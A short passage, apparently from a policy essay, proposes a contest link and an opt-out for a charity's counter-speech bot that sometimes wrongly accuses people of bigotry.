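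**A way to contest a reply** matters most to people whom the bot has wrongly accused of bigotry. The AI Act lets people complain to the authorities, but a public rebuke does its damage within hours. A link in each reply could let them reach a person who can delete it and post a correction. The charity would also learn which dialects and jokes its classifier keeps getting wrong. None of the studies discussed here has tested such a system, so it is unclear how many people would use it.

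**An opt-out** is harder to design, because the people who post the most hate would have a strong reason to use it. A charity could stop addressing someone who opts out but still post a general comment in the thread for bystanders. That would spare the person repeated messages from a machine without letting them block replies that defend the Lithuanian families.
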